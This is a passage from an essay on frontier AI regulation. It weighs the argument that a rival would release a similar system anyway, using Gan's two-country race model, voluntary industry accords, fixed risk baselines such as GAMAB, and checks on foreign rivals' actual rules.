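In Gan's model of two countries, for example, one rule caps the leading country's monthly risk, and another makes its companies wait before they use new models for research. Each rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from the leading country's own AI, but raises the worldwide risk if the other country keeps racing. A regulator that looked only at the risk from its own companies would conclude that both rules had worked. The worldwide risk rises because the rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable, which lets the follower catch up at a dangerous stage. Gan also assumes that the follower's safety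 research is half as productive as the leader's.

Refusal also does harm that is hard to justify if it prevents nothing. People lose the benefits of the system, and defenders may lose access to a tool that attackers will soon have anyway. Even some people who want AI development to stop accept this reasoning in part. Lifland and the AI Futures Project want a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. But if China proved determined to race regardless, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

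The argument that a rival would release a similar system anyway is strongest when the regulator can't control the rival. It is weaker for domestic rivals, because the regulator can apply the same rule to them. If the regulator approves one company's dangerous system because a second domestic company would release another, and then approves the second because of the first, it has created the problem it cites. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns of a similar result among companies, with each behaving recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

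Voluntary agreements don't remove this problem if they leave the pace of development unrestricted. In September 2026, six large AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it neither limits how fast the companies develop AI nor sets any penalties, so each has as much reason to hurry as before. A binding limit on all six would weaken each company's claim that a domestic competitor would take its place.

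Regulators should treat existing models separately from predicted ones. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, a French acronym for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this with how AI companies measure marginal risk, but warns that the companies use different and shifting baselines, so total risk can rise unnoticed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that developers should not compare a new model with every model already available, since some widely copied ones lack adequate safeguards. An AI regulator that borrowed the transport rule would therefore need to choose a reference model with acceptable risks and keep it fixed.

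The regulator should check what rules foreign rivals actually face. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards countries with little oversight, and replies that the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI is "largely a myth". In Rocky Hill, Preston similarly examined Indian coal policy, but most of the policies he found concerned a different kind of coal from the mine's. China's regulation of chatbots would likewise be weak evidence that it restrains the training of dangerous systems.

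Even if a developer proves that a foreign rival would soon replace its system, the regulator doesn't have to approve the release unchanged. In Gan's model, reducing the follower's research or the flow of knowledge from the leader gives the leader more time before the follower catches up. The regulator could try to reduce that flow by making the developer guard its weights better, or by limiting customers' ability to train rival models on the system's answers. A coal authority can't slow down a foreign mine by improving security at a domestic one.
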